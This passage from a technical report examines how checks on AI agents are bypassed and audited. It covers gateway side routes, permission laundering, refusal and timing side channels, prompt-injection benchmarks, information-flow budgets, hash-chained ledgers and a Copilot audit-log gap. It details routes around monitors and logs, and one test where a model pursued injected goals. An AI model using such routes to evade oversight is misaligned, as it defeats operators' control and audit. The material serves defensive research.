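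The workload also started programs. The harness controls did not check those actions, although the table lists programs that a tool call starts as checked. The test harness probably started them directly, without a tool call. If so, they were harness operations, and the workload did not test a fifth route, the table's entry for ordinary subprocesses.

The counts don't show how much real traffic bypasses a control, because a fixed script performs each action once, whereas a real agent might make a thousand tool calls for every file it writes directly. The test also used no attacks, so it doesn't show whether a check in the right place would reach the right verdict. Repeating the plain gateway test with a second harness, OpenClaw, gave the same counts. For that one position, this is some evidence that coverage depends on where the control sits and not on the harness.

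Adding a control can also create a route that wasn't in the inventory. In Singh and Srinivasa's tests, a strict sandbox blocked network access, so the agent failed some legitimate tasks that involved uploading a report. In the larger test, it completed 12 of 24 harmless runs. To restore the uploads, they added a program outside the sandbox that sent approved requests for the agent. The uploads worked again, but they now left by a path that the sandbox didn't control and that an earlier inventory wouldn't include.

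Singh and Srinivasa judged each run from the saved files and from what arrived at the receiving servers, without relying on the controls' logs. A receiving server has the full content of a request, which a kernel record lacks. This method works only for destinations the tester controls, so a company could use it in a test system but not for every website its agents visit.

### Looking for missing checks in the code

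For routes that a test doesn't reach, an auditor can read the control's source code. *guardscope* does this before testing. For each route, it works out what the control would have to intercept, looks for code that intercepts it, and classifies the route as checkable, not checkable, conditional or uncertain. It must cite particular files as evidence for each classification.

Linux developers faced a similar problem in the early 2000s. The Linux Security Modules framework placed hooks throughout the kernel so that a security policy could allow or deny sensitive operations, but a developer could easily forget a hook. *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, 2002) describes a tool that searched for missing hooks automatically. The tool treated each sensitive object as unchecked until the code had called a hook on it, and reported any place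 where an unchecked object reached a protected operation. It found gaps, and the team showed that an attacker could exploit one.

An agent's routes are harder to search by reading code. The Linux kernel is one program with public source code, and the researchers could list the types of object that needed protection. A single request to an AI agent may pass through a harness, a gateway and a tool server from three different companies, and the agent may write and run new code on the way. Reading the code can still find a missing check in one component, but not in a component the auditor doesn't know about, so a kernel record of what actually ran is also useful.

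### Withdrawing a claim when a route stays open

Once an audit finds an open route, the operator has to decide what they can still claim about the control. *Who Holds the Pen?* describes SpecHarness, a system that checks whether an agent has met the requirements of its task and can block an action that would violate one. If even one way around the block remains for a group of actions, SpecHarness no longer counts as impossible to bypass for any action in that group.

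To apply the rule, its developers mapped the tools, subprocesses and file stores that an agent could reach, then ran 1,628 tests. They found 11 bypasses. The 220 tests of direct access mentioned earlier found none of them, and neither did another 660 tests with malformed requests or with permits that had expired or didn't cover the action. All 11 came from the remaining 748 tests:

| What the test tried | Tests | Bypasses |
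|---|---:|---:|
| Another path to the same effect | 176 | 2 |
| Different ways of referring to a file | 264 | 3 |
| Subprocesses | 132 | 4 |
| Fallback procedures | 176 | 2 |

A company that tested only the official route, however thoroughly, would have concluded that its control had no gaps. Subprocesses had the highest bypass rate, about one in every 33 tests.

After the audit, 110 of the 250 mandatory requirements (44%) qualified for the claim that no action could bypass the block. For the other 140, SpecHarness lets the agent act in an isolated area and checks the result before accepting it. This works for a report in a private folder, which SpecHarness can reject, but not for an email, which can't be taken back once the customer has it. SpecHarness can't firmly enforce requirements on actions whose effects it can neither isolate nor observe.

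A claim that covers 44% of the requirements is less impressive than one that covers everything, but an outsider can test it and knows what it leaves out. Its weakness is that the system's own developers drew the map, as with Son's list of paths. A kernel sensor like the one in *guardscope* could reveal effects that no path on the map explains.

### Why watching a route does not close it

Operators often introduce a control in shadow mode, which records decisions but stops nothing, as Kong's detection-only mode does. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) warns that shadow mode can reveal missing connections and badly described actions but cannot show that the control would prevent an effect. For example, the control may record every email the assistant sends but have no way to stop one.

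ZeroGate is a gate that lets an action through only with a signed, single-use pass for that exact action. Wang argues that to enforce this, a company has to put the gate in front of every route in scope, including retries, background workers, programs started from a shell and direct calls that use other credentials. The company must label routes it only observes and leave uncovered routes out of any claim about enforcement. An emergency route can be legitimate if it has its own authorization and leaves a record. A retry procedure that silently sends the request without the gate is a bypass, even if it was meant to keep the service running.

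The prototype doesn't meet this standard if the program that runs the actions is hostile, because that program holds the access credential and the service that carries out the actions accepts its receipt without checking it with the gate. Wang says a real deployment would need to keep the credential where only the gate's trusted side can use it, or let that service verify the approval independently.

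Wang proposes two tests before a company switches from shadow mode to enforcement, though the paper reports no results from them. First, the company should try to call the destination directly with the agent's credentials. Then it should stop the gate and check whether any other worker can still carry out the protected action. At the insurance company, the second test would mean shutting down the gate in a test system and asking the assistant to email a customer. If the message arrives, it took a route that the gate doesn't control, and the receiving server's record of the connection is a good place to start looking for that route.

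## Information that leaves inside permitted requests

Protected information can also leave through the pipeline, inside requests that every check has rightly allowed. Suppose the insurance company's assistant is allowed to read the medical reports attached to claims and to email approved garages. It emails a garage about a repair and mentions that the customer can't drive because of epilepsy. The permission check correctly allows the assistant to read the report and then to send the email, because the garage is an approved address, and the diagnosis leaves the company.

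*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "permission laundering", because a series of permitted calls produces an effect that nobody permitted. It cites tests with a system called ChainFuzzer, which found 365 multi-tool vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 agent applications. A content filter on the email might catch the word "epilepsy", but to catch every such leak it would have to recognise the diagnosis however the model phrased it.

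### Leaks through refusals, sizes and timing

A refusal can also reveal information. If the assistant tries to open a fraud file and the system returns "access denied" instead of "no such file", that response shows that an investigation exists. The model can then mention the investigation in an email without having read the file.

*Causality Laundering* describes a defence for this case. Its proxy records each refusal in the graph it uses to track where data came from, and links the refusal to the next tool call. The policy can then block that call if it would send data outside. The proxy can't observe whether the refusal influenced the model, so it will sometimes flag a harmless call. It blocked the attack in all three test scenarios, one of which used a refusal. That is a very small test. A simpler precaution is to give the same answer for forbidden and missing files, although employees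 then can't tell which problem they have.

The size and timing of messages can reveal information to someone who can't read them. When a chat service streams an answer, it sends a series of encrypted packets whose sizes and intervals partly depend on the text. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or showed on 28 language models that an observer on the network could use this pattern to identify the topic of a prompt.

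Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a summary of the research, describes how researchers trained classifiers to distinguish questions about the legality of money laundering from 11,716 unrelated questions. They projected the results to 10,000 conversations, only one of them on the target topic. For many models, every conversation the classifier flagged would be on that topic, though it would find only 5% to 50% of the conversations about it. Microsoft warns that these projections depend on limited test data.

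No check on the prompt or the answer would detect this leak, because the text may be harmless. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure now add random text of varying length to each streamed message to hide its size, and Mistral does something similar. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure too small to matter in practice. According to CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic*, none of the tested countermeasures eliminated the leak, and one of them, sending fake packets, used up to three times the bandwidth. Sending the answer only once it is complete, as some services do for their output checks, would hide the intervals between pieces but not the total length.

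### Eight rules for carrying out a call

Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tests what checks on each call can achieve and where they stop working. The benchmark is for agents that reach their tools through MCP, and has eight rules:

1. A tool's description can't give anyone permission to do anything.
2. A person's approval can't replace a missing permission.
3. The system itself works out which file or other resource a call would reach, whatever the caller claims.
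4. A permission belongs to an identified caller, who may be someone acting for the owner.
5. A permission covers a particular action on a particular resource, and ends when it expires or someone revokes it.
6. When data moves through the system's transfer function, the system checks who holds the data and whether the destination may receive that kind of data.
7. Every refused attempt leaves its own record.
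8. A request must state the protocol details it relies on, and an approval works once, for the request it was given for.

Liu wrote 25 legitimate workflows and 18 attack cases that break these rules. A script, not a model, attempts each action. Liu then built two systems that enforce all eight rules. One, HCP, is a central program that manages permissions, data and tasks. The other is a gateway and a tool service with an access list. The two systems share no policy or runtime code.

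| Set-up | Attacks prevented, of 18 | Attacks adequately recorded, of 18 | Legitimate tasks completed, of 25 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No checks on execution | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Connection controls, operator approves prompts | 7 | 14 | 24 |
| Connection controls, operator declines risky prompts | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| HCP | 18 | 18 | 25 |
| Gateway with access list | 18 | 18 | 25 |

The connection controls include a scan of tool descriptions, a check on who owns a file and a prompt for human approval. They refused one legitimate task, reading someone else's file with permission, because the ownership check didn't allow for delegation. Declining risky prompts stopped more attacks but also nearly half of the legitimate work.

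The two perfect scores are good evidence that the rules can work in either a central program or a gateway, but weaker evidence that the rules are sufficient, because Liu wrote the rules, the attacks and both systems.

The scripted cases also don't test every check. Liu removed 16 mechanisms from HCP, one at a time, and reran all 43 cases. In seven variants, no additional attack succeeded. One of the seven had lost only its audit log, which isn't meant to stop attacks. For the other six, a separate test aimed at the missing check revealed the fault. A company that relied on the 18 attacks alone could lose any of those six checks and still see no successful attack.

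Scripts can't show how often a model would attempt an attack either. Liu put malicious text into 24 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. A GPT model received the text in 141 of 144 sessions and never attempted the attacker's goal. A DeepSeek model achieved four such goals without controls. With controls, it made ten calls towards them, and the two systems blocked all ten. None of the three other models in a follow-up attempted the attacker's goal.

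The permissions in those tests were strict because Liu derived them from each task's reference solution. In sessions without malicious text in the follow-up, the models completed 68 of 69 tasks with no controls, 60 of 68 with the gateway and 59 of 67 with HCP. Most of the refused writes in the two studies differed in substance from the reference solution, but a user might have accepted some of them.

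### Why a record does not count as prevention

Liu scores prevention by what happened, such as whether a file changed or the caller received protected text, and scores the log separately. One attack under the connection controls used an already revoked reference. The system returned an empty answer, so nothing leaked, but it left no adequate record of the attempt. A benchmark that scored prevention by refusals in the log would have counted this attack as successful.

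The opposite error, assuming that the system stopped an attack because it logged the attack in detail, is more dangerous. Under the same controls, 14 attacks left adequate records but only seven failed. At least eight attacks succeeded and left records good enough to investigate.

An adequate record of a permission decision has to identify the caller, action, resource, decision and reason, and belong to the current attempt. Suppose a manager approves one refund and an attacker later tries to reuse that approval. The log contains a complete record of the first refund, but that record isn't evidence about the second attempt. The system gives each attempt its own correlation ID so the scorer can tell the attempts apart.

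Crashes and timeouts don't count as prevention. In one case, the operator's policy of declining prompts blocked the legitimate first action, so the test never reached the replay. Liu marked the result as inconclusive because the replay defence hadn't been tested.

### Permissions, budgets and sealed references

Liu tested the limits of these rules with real MCP servers on an isolated network, using 132 combinations of workflow and control. Permissions on individual calls stopped the agent from writing to files it had no right to change. But when the agent read a secret and put it in an ordinary argument of a permitted call, both of Liu's systems delivered the secret, as if there had been no control. Rule 6 didn't help because the text had not gone through the transfer function.

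*ChainCaps* addresses this with budgets. Each piece of data carries a list of the places it may go, and when a tool combines several pieces, the result may go only where all of them were allowed to go. For a tool $t$ that turns inputs $x_1,\dots,x_k$ into an output $y$, the budget is

$$B(y) = \text{Pass}(t) \cap B(x_1) \cap \dots \cap B(x_k)$$

Here $\text{Pass}(t)$ is the widest budget that the tool's settings allow for its output. If a medical report may appear only on a claims handler's screen, while a price list may also go to garages, a summary of both may appear only on that screen.

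The model may have read both documents before it writes an email, and nobody can tell which document influenced which words. *ChainCaps* therefore gives new text the combined budget of everything in the model's context. After the assistant reads the medical report, it can't email a garage even to ask about opening hours.

Jiang and colleagues tested *ChainCaps* with five models. The attack success rate was between 25% and 68% without it and no higher than 4.8% with it, and the agents still completed at least 96% of the legitimate tasks. However, *ChainCaps* wrongly blocked 45% of a set of harder legitimate tasks, or 20% if it cleared the budget between tasks. Protection also depends on accurate settings. In one comparison, *ChainCaps* blocked every attack with settings written by experts but only 27.3% with naive settings.

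A sealed reference keeps the secret out of the model's context. When the assistant opens the medical report, the system stores the text and returns only an identifier, such as "document 58". To save the report in the claims folder, the assistant passes the identifier to the transfer function. The system checks that the assistant holds the reference, that nobody has revoked it and that the folder may receive medical data, then copies the text into the folder. If the assistant puts the identifier in an email to a garage, the garage receives only the words "document 58".

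| Workflow | Permission for each call | Session budget | Sealed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to a file without permission | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Copy a secret to a file or website not meant to receive it | Leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Save a secret in a permitted private file | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| Send an unrelated note after reading a secret | Completed | Refused | Completed |
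| Send a secret the agent already knows | Leaked | Blocked | Leaked |
| Copy a secret with a missing or wrong label | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |

The session budget kept the secrets from leaving only because it refused any outside message after a sensitive read. Liu chose some workflows to expose that weakness, so the table doesn't show how often the budget would interfere with normal work. Sealed references did much better and added at most 0.2 milliseconds to the typical time for copying a file.

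The table shows two ways sealed references can still fail. If the employee has already pasted the diagnosis into the chat, sealing the report doesn't remove the diagnosis from the model's context. If nobody has labelled the report as sensitive, the system returns its text as usual. A company could look for missing labels by placing known test secrets in each data source and checking whether the agent receives text or an identifier.

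Sealed references also make some legitimate work impossible. Liu's sealed version would not display a classified note even to a user entitled to see it, and a model can't summarise a report from an identifier. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. Its system, Fides, hides sensitive results in named variables, much like sealed references. When the agent needs something from a variable, a second language model with no tools reads the hidden text and replies in a fixed format. For example, it might answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether the customer needs a courtesy car. That answer still comes from the medical report, so the policy has to specify whether it may go to the garage.

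### The limit on any monitor that watches one run

Better filters can't remove this problem entirely. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a mechanism can enforce if it watches a program run and stops it before a violation. This class includes reference monitors and firewalls. For a policy $P$ on a set of possible runs $\Pi$, such a mechanism needs a test $\hat{P}$ that it can apply to each run alone:

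$$P(\Pi) \iff \forall \sigma \in \Pi:\ \hat{P}(\sigma)$$

A single run can show that the rule "The assistant never emails an unapproved address" was broken, because the first forbidden email breaks it. A single run isn't enough to judge "The assistant's messages reveal nothing about the diagnosis", because whether a message reveals the diagnosis depends partly on what the assistant would have written in another possible run with a different diagnosis.

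*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this limit to AI agents. In its example, an assistant arranging a meeting may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. The assistant offers ten o'clock if the user's busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and eleven if it holds a confidential job interview. The user is free at both times, so neither offer is wrong by itself, but the difference between them leaks why the user is busy.

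In simplified notation, let $v(t)$ be everything the assistant was allowed to use in run $t$, and $o(t)$ the part of its output that matters to the policy. The rule for any two runs is

$$v(t) = v(t') \Rightarrow o(t) = o(t')$$

A single run always satisfies this rule because its output matches itself. A monitor that observes one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't flag any run, so it misses every leak of this kind. The earlier result in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, that each violation ends in a particular step, doesn't apply because no step in either run is a violation.

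Schneider shows that several monitors used together enforce the combination of their policies, which is still a test on single runs. Adding a seventh check to a fixed chain of six may therefore catch more forbidden content, but the chain still can't enforce exactly the rule that no information flows. Complete mediation doesn't remove this limit, since Schneider's argument already assumes that the monitor receives every relevant step.

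Pandey and colleagues also gave nine language models the two versions of the calendar case and similar scenarios. When the models judged one action at a time, eight blocked nothing in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked something in three. When the models saw both runs together, eight detected the leak every time, and the other detected it in 17 trials. The 30 trials used only ten scenarios, so the results are weak evidence of how well models would do on real traffic.

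They also don't show that agents often leak in this way. In 80 scheduling sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Pandey and colleagues found no such leak. But monitoring each session separately couldn't have ruled one out, and a different model might behave differently.

### What stricter monitors and labels can recover

A monitor can prevent a leak by enforcing a stricter rule that also forbids some harmless runs. Schneider's example is a ban on sending any message after reading a file, which is easy to enforce but blocks harmless messages too. The session budgets in Liu's test also blocked something harmless when they refused the unrelated note.

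A less restrictive monitor can keep a running total of what has been shared. Pandey and colleagues tested an agent that could share calendar details up to a limit, and it exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the agent's purpose, it still exceeded the limit in 20. A guard that added up everything the agent had shared prevented all the violations and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. No single action breaks the limit, but this guard can catch the violation because all the sharing that counts toward the total happens within one run.

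Data labels can restore protection against direct copying. Costa and colleagues call this guarantee "explicit secrecy" and report that Fides stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark when it had suitable policies. But labels don't catch the calendar leak, because the assistant never copies the word "interview" into its message. Treating every decision the assistant makes after reading the calendar as sensitive would catch the leak, but it would also block nearly every later message.

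Labels that can only become stricter eventually leave an agent with little it can do. *APPA* (2026) tries to avoid this by doing sensitive work in a temporary branch of the agent. The branch takes on the stricter label, returns a result in a limited format and then disappears, so the main agent can continue with its original label. Monitors that hold actions back and release them later, as Kairos does, can enforce more policies than monitors that only stop a run, according to the review of earlier research in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), but they still observe only one run.

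To detect the calendar leak without false alarms, an auditor has to compare runs. The company could give a test copy of the assistant the same free and busy slots with different reasons behind them, then compare its offers. A language model's output varies from run to run, so a single difference could be chance. The auditor therefore needs many runs, and even those provide only statistical evidence of a leak.

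Preventing the leak can be simpler than detecting it. Pandey and colleagues suggest generating each message using only the information allowed for its purpose. The scheduling assistant would receive a list of free and busy slots without the reasons, so its choice of slot couldn't depend on them. But it also couldn't use the reasons to help its user, for example by leaving an hour free after a difficult interview.

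## Using correlation IDs and audit ledgers to find skipped checks

A company can also look for skipped checks afterwards by comparing what left the system with the records from its checks. To check one email from the insurance assistant, an auditor can use the request's correlation ID to find the employee's prompt, the verdicts on it, the model's proposal and the mail server's receipt among millions of log entries from several programs.

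*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* describes a lender that began without correlation IDs. US lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons, so they need to be able to reconstruct each decision. This lender used agents to verify applicants' identities, and each tool call left a log entry that was good enough for debugging. But nothing linked the entries to an applicant's case, so auditors who started from a case couldn't reliably find the documents and policies behind its outcome. The lender then required every tool call to carry the case's ID, which meant changing and retesting every tool.

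### Where the ID comes from and how it gets lost

The first component that the company trusts should create the ID. In the insurance example, this is the gateway, which creates the ID when a request arrives, before any check runs, and attaches it to everything it sends on. Each later component copies the ID into its records and passes it along.

Work that happens later is harder to trace. If the assistant schedules an email for tomorrow, the program that sends it has no connection to the employee's request, so the harness has to store the request's correlation ID in the scheduled job.

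Each retry needs its own ID. The retry function described earlier resends a shortened tool call straight to the tool. If the resent call carries only the request's ID, the log will contain a passed check and a completed call under that ID, which looks normal. If each attempt has a separate ID, the auditor can see that the second attempt has no check record. For the same reason, Liu's benchmark requires separate evidence for each attempt.

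Each sub-agent needs its own ID and the ID of the task that created it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which uses another company's software to fetch sensitive data. If the log contains only the second agent's call, an auditor can't trace the task to the agent that started it. According to the paper, current agent tools rarely record retries, approvals and hand-overs as identifiable steps.

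| Fault | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The client supplies the ID | A caller can attach a request to someone else's records | The gateway creates its own ID and keeps the client's in a separate field |
| Two requests share an ID | A check on one request appears to cover the other | The gateway rejects an ID that already exists |
| A component drops the ID at a hand-over | Later records exist, but belong to no request | Each tool refuses calls without an ID |

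The public code that accompanies *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* includes tool servers in which a lost correlation ID causes an error that a developer will notice.

### One recorded draft for every execution

Once records have reliable identifiers, a program can use rules to test whether they are consistent. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies such a rule for a gateway between agents and business software. When an agent asks to change something, the gateway saves a draft recording the proposed action, its risk level and the policy in force at the time. By default, a person has to approve the draft before the gateway carries out the action. An operator can allow some actions to run automatically for a limited period, but the gateway still saves a draft first, so a draft doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the action.

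The rule is that every execution record refers to exactly one recorded draft. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of execution records and $\mathcal{D}$ the set of drafts,

$$\forall e \in \mathcal{E}\ \ \exists!\, d \in \mathcal{D}:\quad \text{draftId}(e) = \text{id}(d)$$

The symbol $\exists!$ means "there is exactly one", so each execution record must match exactly one draft. If a refund skipped drafting and approval, its execution record has no matching draft and violates this requirement. A record that matches two drafts, perhaps because a retry created a duplicate, also violates it, because an auditor couldn't tell which approval covered the refund.

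Some invented refunds show how far the rule reaches:

| What the records contain | Rule satisfied? | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Refund 1 refers to draft 1, which exists once | Yes | Normal operation |
| Refund 2 refers to a draft that doesn't exist | No, existence fails | The refund skipped the draft, or the system lost the draft |
| Refund 3 refers to an identifier that two drafts share | No, uniqueness fails | A retry created a duplicate draft |
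| Refunds 4 and 5 both refer to draft 4 | Yes | The customer received the money twice |
| Refund 6 has no execution record | Yes | The refund took a route outside the gateway |

The rule allows the double payment because it ties each execution to one draft but lets the same draft be executed more than once. OpenPort handles repeats with idempotency keys, identifiers that an application attaches to one intended action. If the same application sends the same key again, the gateway must not repeat the action and should return the earlier result. The key is optional for most actions, but a high-risk action can't run automatically without one.

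Refund 6 is the more serious problem. The rule starts from the execution records, so it can't apply to an action that left no record. It depends on Zhu and colleagues' assumption that agents can reach the application only through the gateway.

There is little evidence that software follows the rule. Version 0.1.0 of the OpenPort software passed its 20 unit tests, but Zhu and colleagues list as future work both tests of whether every permitted, refused and failed action leaves a record and tests of repeated idempotency keys.

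### Numbered events in the finance ledger

The ledger in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* is an attempt to make missing records visible. Within each case, every event receives the next number when the system adds it to the ledger. A simple application with one tool call would produce seven events:

| Number | Event |
|---:|---|
| 1 | The system removed personal data from the application |
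| 2 | The system retrieved the current policy |
| 3 | The model planned the steps |
| 4 | The gate approved a tool call, which is about to start |
| 5 | The tool call finished |
| 6 | The model assessed the results |
| 7 | The system recorded a decision |

Before the decision takes effect, a program collects all the events with the case's ID and tests them. If someone has deleted event 5, the numbers jump from 4 to 6 and the case fails. Deleting event 7, the decision, leaves no gap in the numbers, but the program marks the case as incomplete because it requires a decision. A crash during the tool call leaves event 4 without a matching completion. Any case that fails or is incomplete goes to a person.

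The paper proves that the program returns "complete" exactly when five conditions hold: every event belongs to the case, the agent used only permitted tools, the policy was current, the model received no personal data, and an auditor can reconstruct the decision. But the theorem assumes the gate is the only route to a tool and every model call goes through the controlled path. If a developer has left a script that queries the credit bureau directly with the agent's own credentials, the query never reaches the gate, so the ledger assigns it no number. Events 1 to 7 are all present, and the program returns "complete" for a case that contained an unchecked call.

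The paper acknowledges this and calls such side routes the main failure in practice. They were a realistic risk at this lender because its agents originally had service accounts with far more access than their tasks required.

The numbering also detects fewer omissions than the paper sometimes claims. The paper says in one passage that any omitted event leaves a gap, but elsewhere that its gap test doesn't detect events that were never added. The second statement is correct, because the ledger assigns a number only when it adds an event. If an event is never added, the next one gets the number it would have had. A gap therefore means that a record had a number and then disappeared. Issuing the number before each step begins would also reveal steps that started but left no record, because their numbers would be unused. It still wouldn't help with the developer's script, which never requests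 a number.

The theorem also assumes that the ledger is protected from changes, contains every field the tests need, and relies on correct information about permissions and policies. The last assumption can fail without an attack. At the lender, the compliance team dropped an extra identity check for some customers, but the agent kept applying the old policy because the new one was still waiting for sign-off. Internal audit found the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed. All the required steps can run and leave complete records while the agent applies an outdated rule.

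A test in the public code generates random cases with invented data and confirms that the program's result agrees with the five conditions. According to the paper, auditors at the lender could reconstruct the full chain of tool calls for any case after the change, but outsiders can't verify this because the lender's records are confidential.

### What a hash chain can and cannot show

Sequence numbers don't protect the contents of a record. Someone could change "refused" to "approved" in event 4 without affecting the numbering. A hash chain like those in Anima OS and enclawed makes such a change detectable, because each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before. If $r_t$ is record number $t$ and $H$ is a hash function, the fingerprint of that entry is

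$$h_t = H(r_t, h_{t-1})$$

Changing record 4 changes $h_4$. Entry 5 still contains the old $h_4$, so anyone who recalculates the chain finds a mismatch there. Restoring the match would require changing entry 5 and every entry after it.

A person who controls the whole file can change an entry and recalculate the hashes that follow, since calculating hashes takes no secret. They can also delete the latest entries, as enclawed's operator can. To detect both, the company can regularly send the latest hash and entry number to a separate machine that the log's administrators can't change, without copying every record. If it does so every minute, any change to an entry more than a minute old will conflict with the copy. Digital signatures offer similar protection against alteration, as long as anyone who can rewrite the log doesn't hold the signing key.

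Nian and colleagues rank logs by how well they resist tampering, from no protection through append-only storage and hash chains to signatures. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. Delay is unlikely to be the reason so few do, because checking an action in advance and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds in their tests.

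None of these methods can detect that a record was never written. The chain links only the entries it receives, and a call that bypasses the gateway adds nothing to any fingerprint. In *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, He and Yu (2026) use a chain whose entries contain enough detail to replay a decision: the agent's proposal, its justification, the verdict, the action carried out, and hashes of the system's state and of the previous entry. But they have to assume that every change to the system goes through the component that writes the chain. The finance ledger and OpenPort need the same assumption, and a log that only the gateway writes can't provide evidence for it.

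### Reconciling 100,000 calls

Finding calls that never reached the gateway requires a ground truth record, one made independently of the gateway. For model calls, the provider's usage record is a good choice, because the provider normally counts every call in order to bill for it. Suppose the insurance company compares one day of that record with its own logs:

| Calls that day | Number |
|---|---:|
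| In the provider's usage record | 100,000 |
| Of those, with an input-check record | 99,950 |
| Of those, with an output-check record too | 99,930 |

There is no input-check record for 50 calls, or 0.05%. Another 20, or 0.02%, have an input-check record but no output-check record.

The auditor has to match the calls one by one, because totals can agree by accident. If 50 of the provider's 100,000 calls have no input check record, but the input check also refused 50 prompts that never went to the provider, the gateway's log will still contain 100,000 input checks. Matching requires a shared identifier, so the gateway has to save the provider's ID for each call next to its own. The auditor should also allow time for late records, since a call just before midnight may have an output check just after it.

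The 50 calls either bypassed the gateway or went through it and lost their records. The key used for each call helps to show which happened. If the gateway has its own key for the provider, as PayPal's does, a call made with any other key bypassed it. A call made with the gateway's key could mean a lost record or a stolen key. Timing helps too. If 45 of the 50 calls happened during a two-minute failure of the log server, those 45 most likely lost their records, although the same failure could also have stopped the checks.

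The other 20 may be aborted answers, lost logs or skipped checks. If an employee closed the window before any text left the gateway, no output check was necessary. The auditor can confirm this from the gateway's delivery record. If the employee received any text, either the check ran and its record was lost, or the check didn't run.

The auditor can then report that 99,930 calls have both records and 70 need an explanation. Counting all 70 as bypasses would exaggerate the problem, but dismissing them as logging errors could leave a route around the checks undetected.

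Even the 99,930 calls with both records may not have been examined, because a check can write a log entry without examining anything, as LiteLLM's hooks could. The company therefore still needs marker tests to show that its checks work. The usage record also covers only the company's own account with that provider, so it won't show an employee pasting a medical report into a personal account. For an agent's other actions, such as changing files, the company needs a different ground truth, like the kernel records that Toyoda and colleagues used.

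### What a sample of 3,000 calls can show

A computer can match all 100,000 calls, but some questions need a person, such as whether the output check examined the text that the user received. The auditor may then have to rely on a sample. If a share $p$ of all calls has a gap, the chance of finding none in 3,000 random calls is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

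$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.001$$

If an auditor samples 3,000 calls and finds no gap, the rate of unchecked calls could still be as high as about 0.1%, or 100 a day at this company. The real rate in the example is lower, since 70 of the 100,000 calls lack a record. A random sample of 3,000 would miss all 70 about one time in eight. To lower the limit to 0.01%, the auditor would need to check about 30,000 calls and find no gap.

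The auditor also has to draw the sample from the provider's record, because a sample from the gateway's log, however large, can't include calls that bypassed the gateway.

### Copilot's missing file names

In 2025, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot left gaps in a log that many companies depend on. Copilot can read a company's files to answer an employee's question, and Microsoft automatically logs these interactions for companies that have auditing switched on. On 4 July, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed missing entries while testing a product that uses this log. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he reports that if a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, the log didn't show that Copilot had read the file. Entries could also go missing by chance.

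The accounts differ slightly on what was missing. Korman calls the log "empty" in such cases, while Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an event that was logged without the file's name. The effect is much the same for an investigator who wants to know who read a particular file, but a search for missing events would not find an event that lacks only a file name, because it still has its place in the sequence. To find it, the company would have to test whether each event contains the required fields.

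Copilot could read only files that the user was already allowed to open, so neither account describes a skipped permission check. But an employee about to join a competitor could have gone through confidential files without leaving the usual trace. According to Korman, Copilot's reads don't appear in the log as ordinary file access, and he considers that correct. As a result, the customer had no ordinary file-access entry to compare with the faulty one.

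Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft, which told him that a full fix would be out on 17 August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but didn't give it a CVE number. Korman quotes the company as saying that it issues those numbers when customers have to take action, and this fix reached Copilot automatically. On 14 August, Microsoft told him it had no plans to inform customers. He objected that the fix didn't repair old logs, and that companies relying on those logs for legal or medical-privacy purposes needed to know they might be incomplete.

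There is good evidence that the flaw existed. Office 365 for IT Pros tried a similar prompt after the fix and found the file details in the log. Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* and heise online's *AI assistant* both report that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity showed the problem at a conference in August 2024, a year before the fix. Microsoft's reasons are known mainly from Korman's account of the exchange with Microsoft. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions no reported harm, but incomplete logs would also make harm harder to find.

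### Whether detection is enough

Logs help detect skipped checks but don't prevent them. For example, if the assistant has already emailed an unchecked diagnosis to a garage, the email can't be unsent by logging it, however complete the log is.

A record can prevent some failures if the system requires it before acting. The finance ledger must store the "about to start" event before a tool runs, so no tool call can proceed while the ledger is down. The final test also holds the lending decision until the evidence is complete. Neither measure stops a script that bypasses the gate, and the final test can't undo what the tools have already done.

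The sooner a company detects a route nobody knew about, the fewer requests go unchecked. The forgotten endpoint in the first example let through 1,000 unchecked requests a day. A company that reconciles its records every night could find it after roughly 1,000 requests, while one that waits for a quarterly audit could let through 90,000. A company can't prevent unchecked requests on a route it doesn't know about, and reconciliation is one of the few ways to find such a route.

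### Why a missing record does not prove a bypass

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) counts an action as bypassing a gate if the events that produced it didn't go through the gate, whatever the log contains. The preprint, from the security company Havenlon, treats the power to create, keep or suppress evidence as separate from the power to carry out an action. So a missing record doesn't prove a bypass, because someone may have lost or suppressed the record of an action that went through the gate.

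| | The action went through the gate | The action went round the gate |
|---|---|---|
| **The log has a matching record** | Normal operation, or a gate that someone has disabled or compromised | A forged record, or a record from another attempt |
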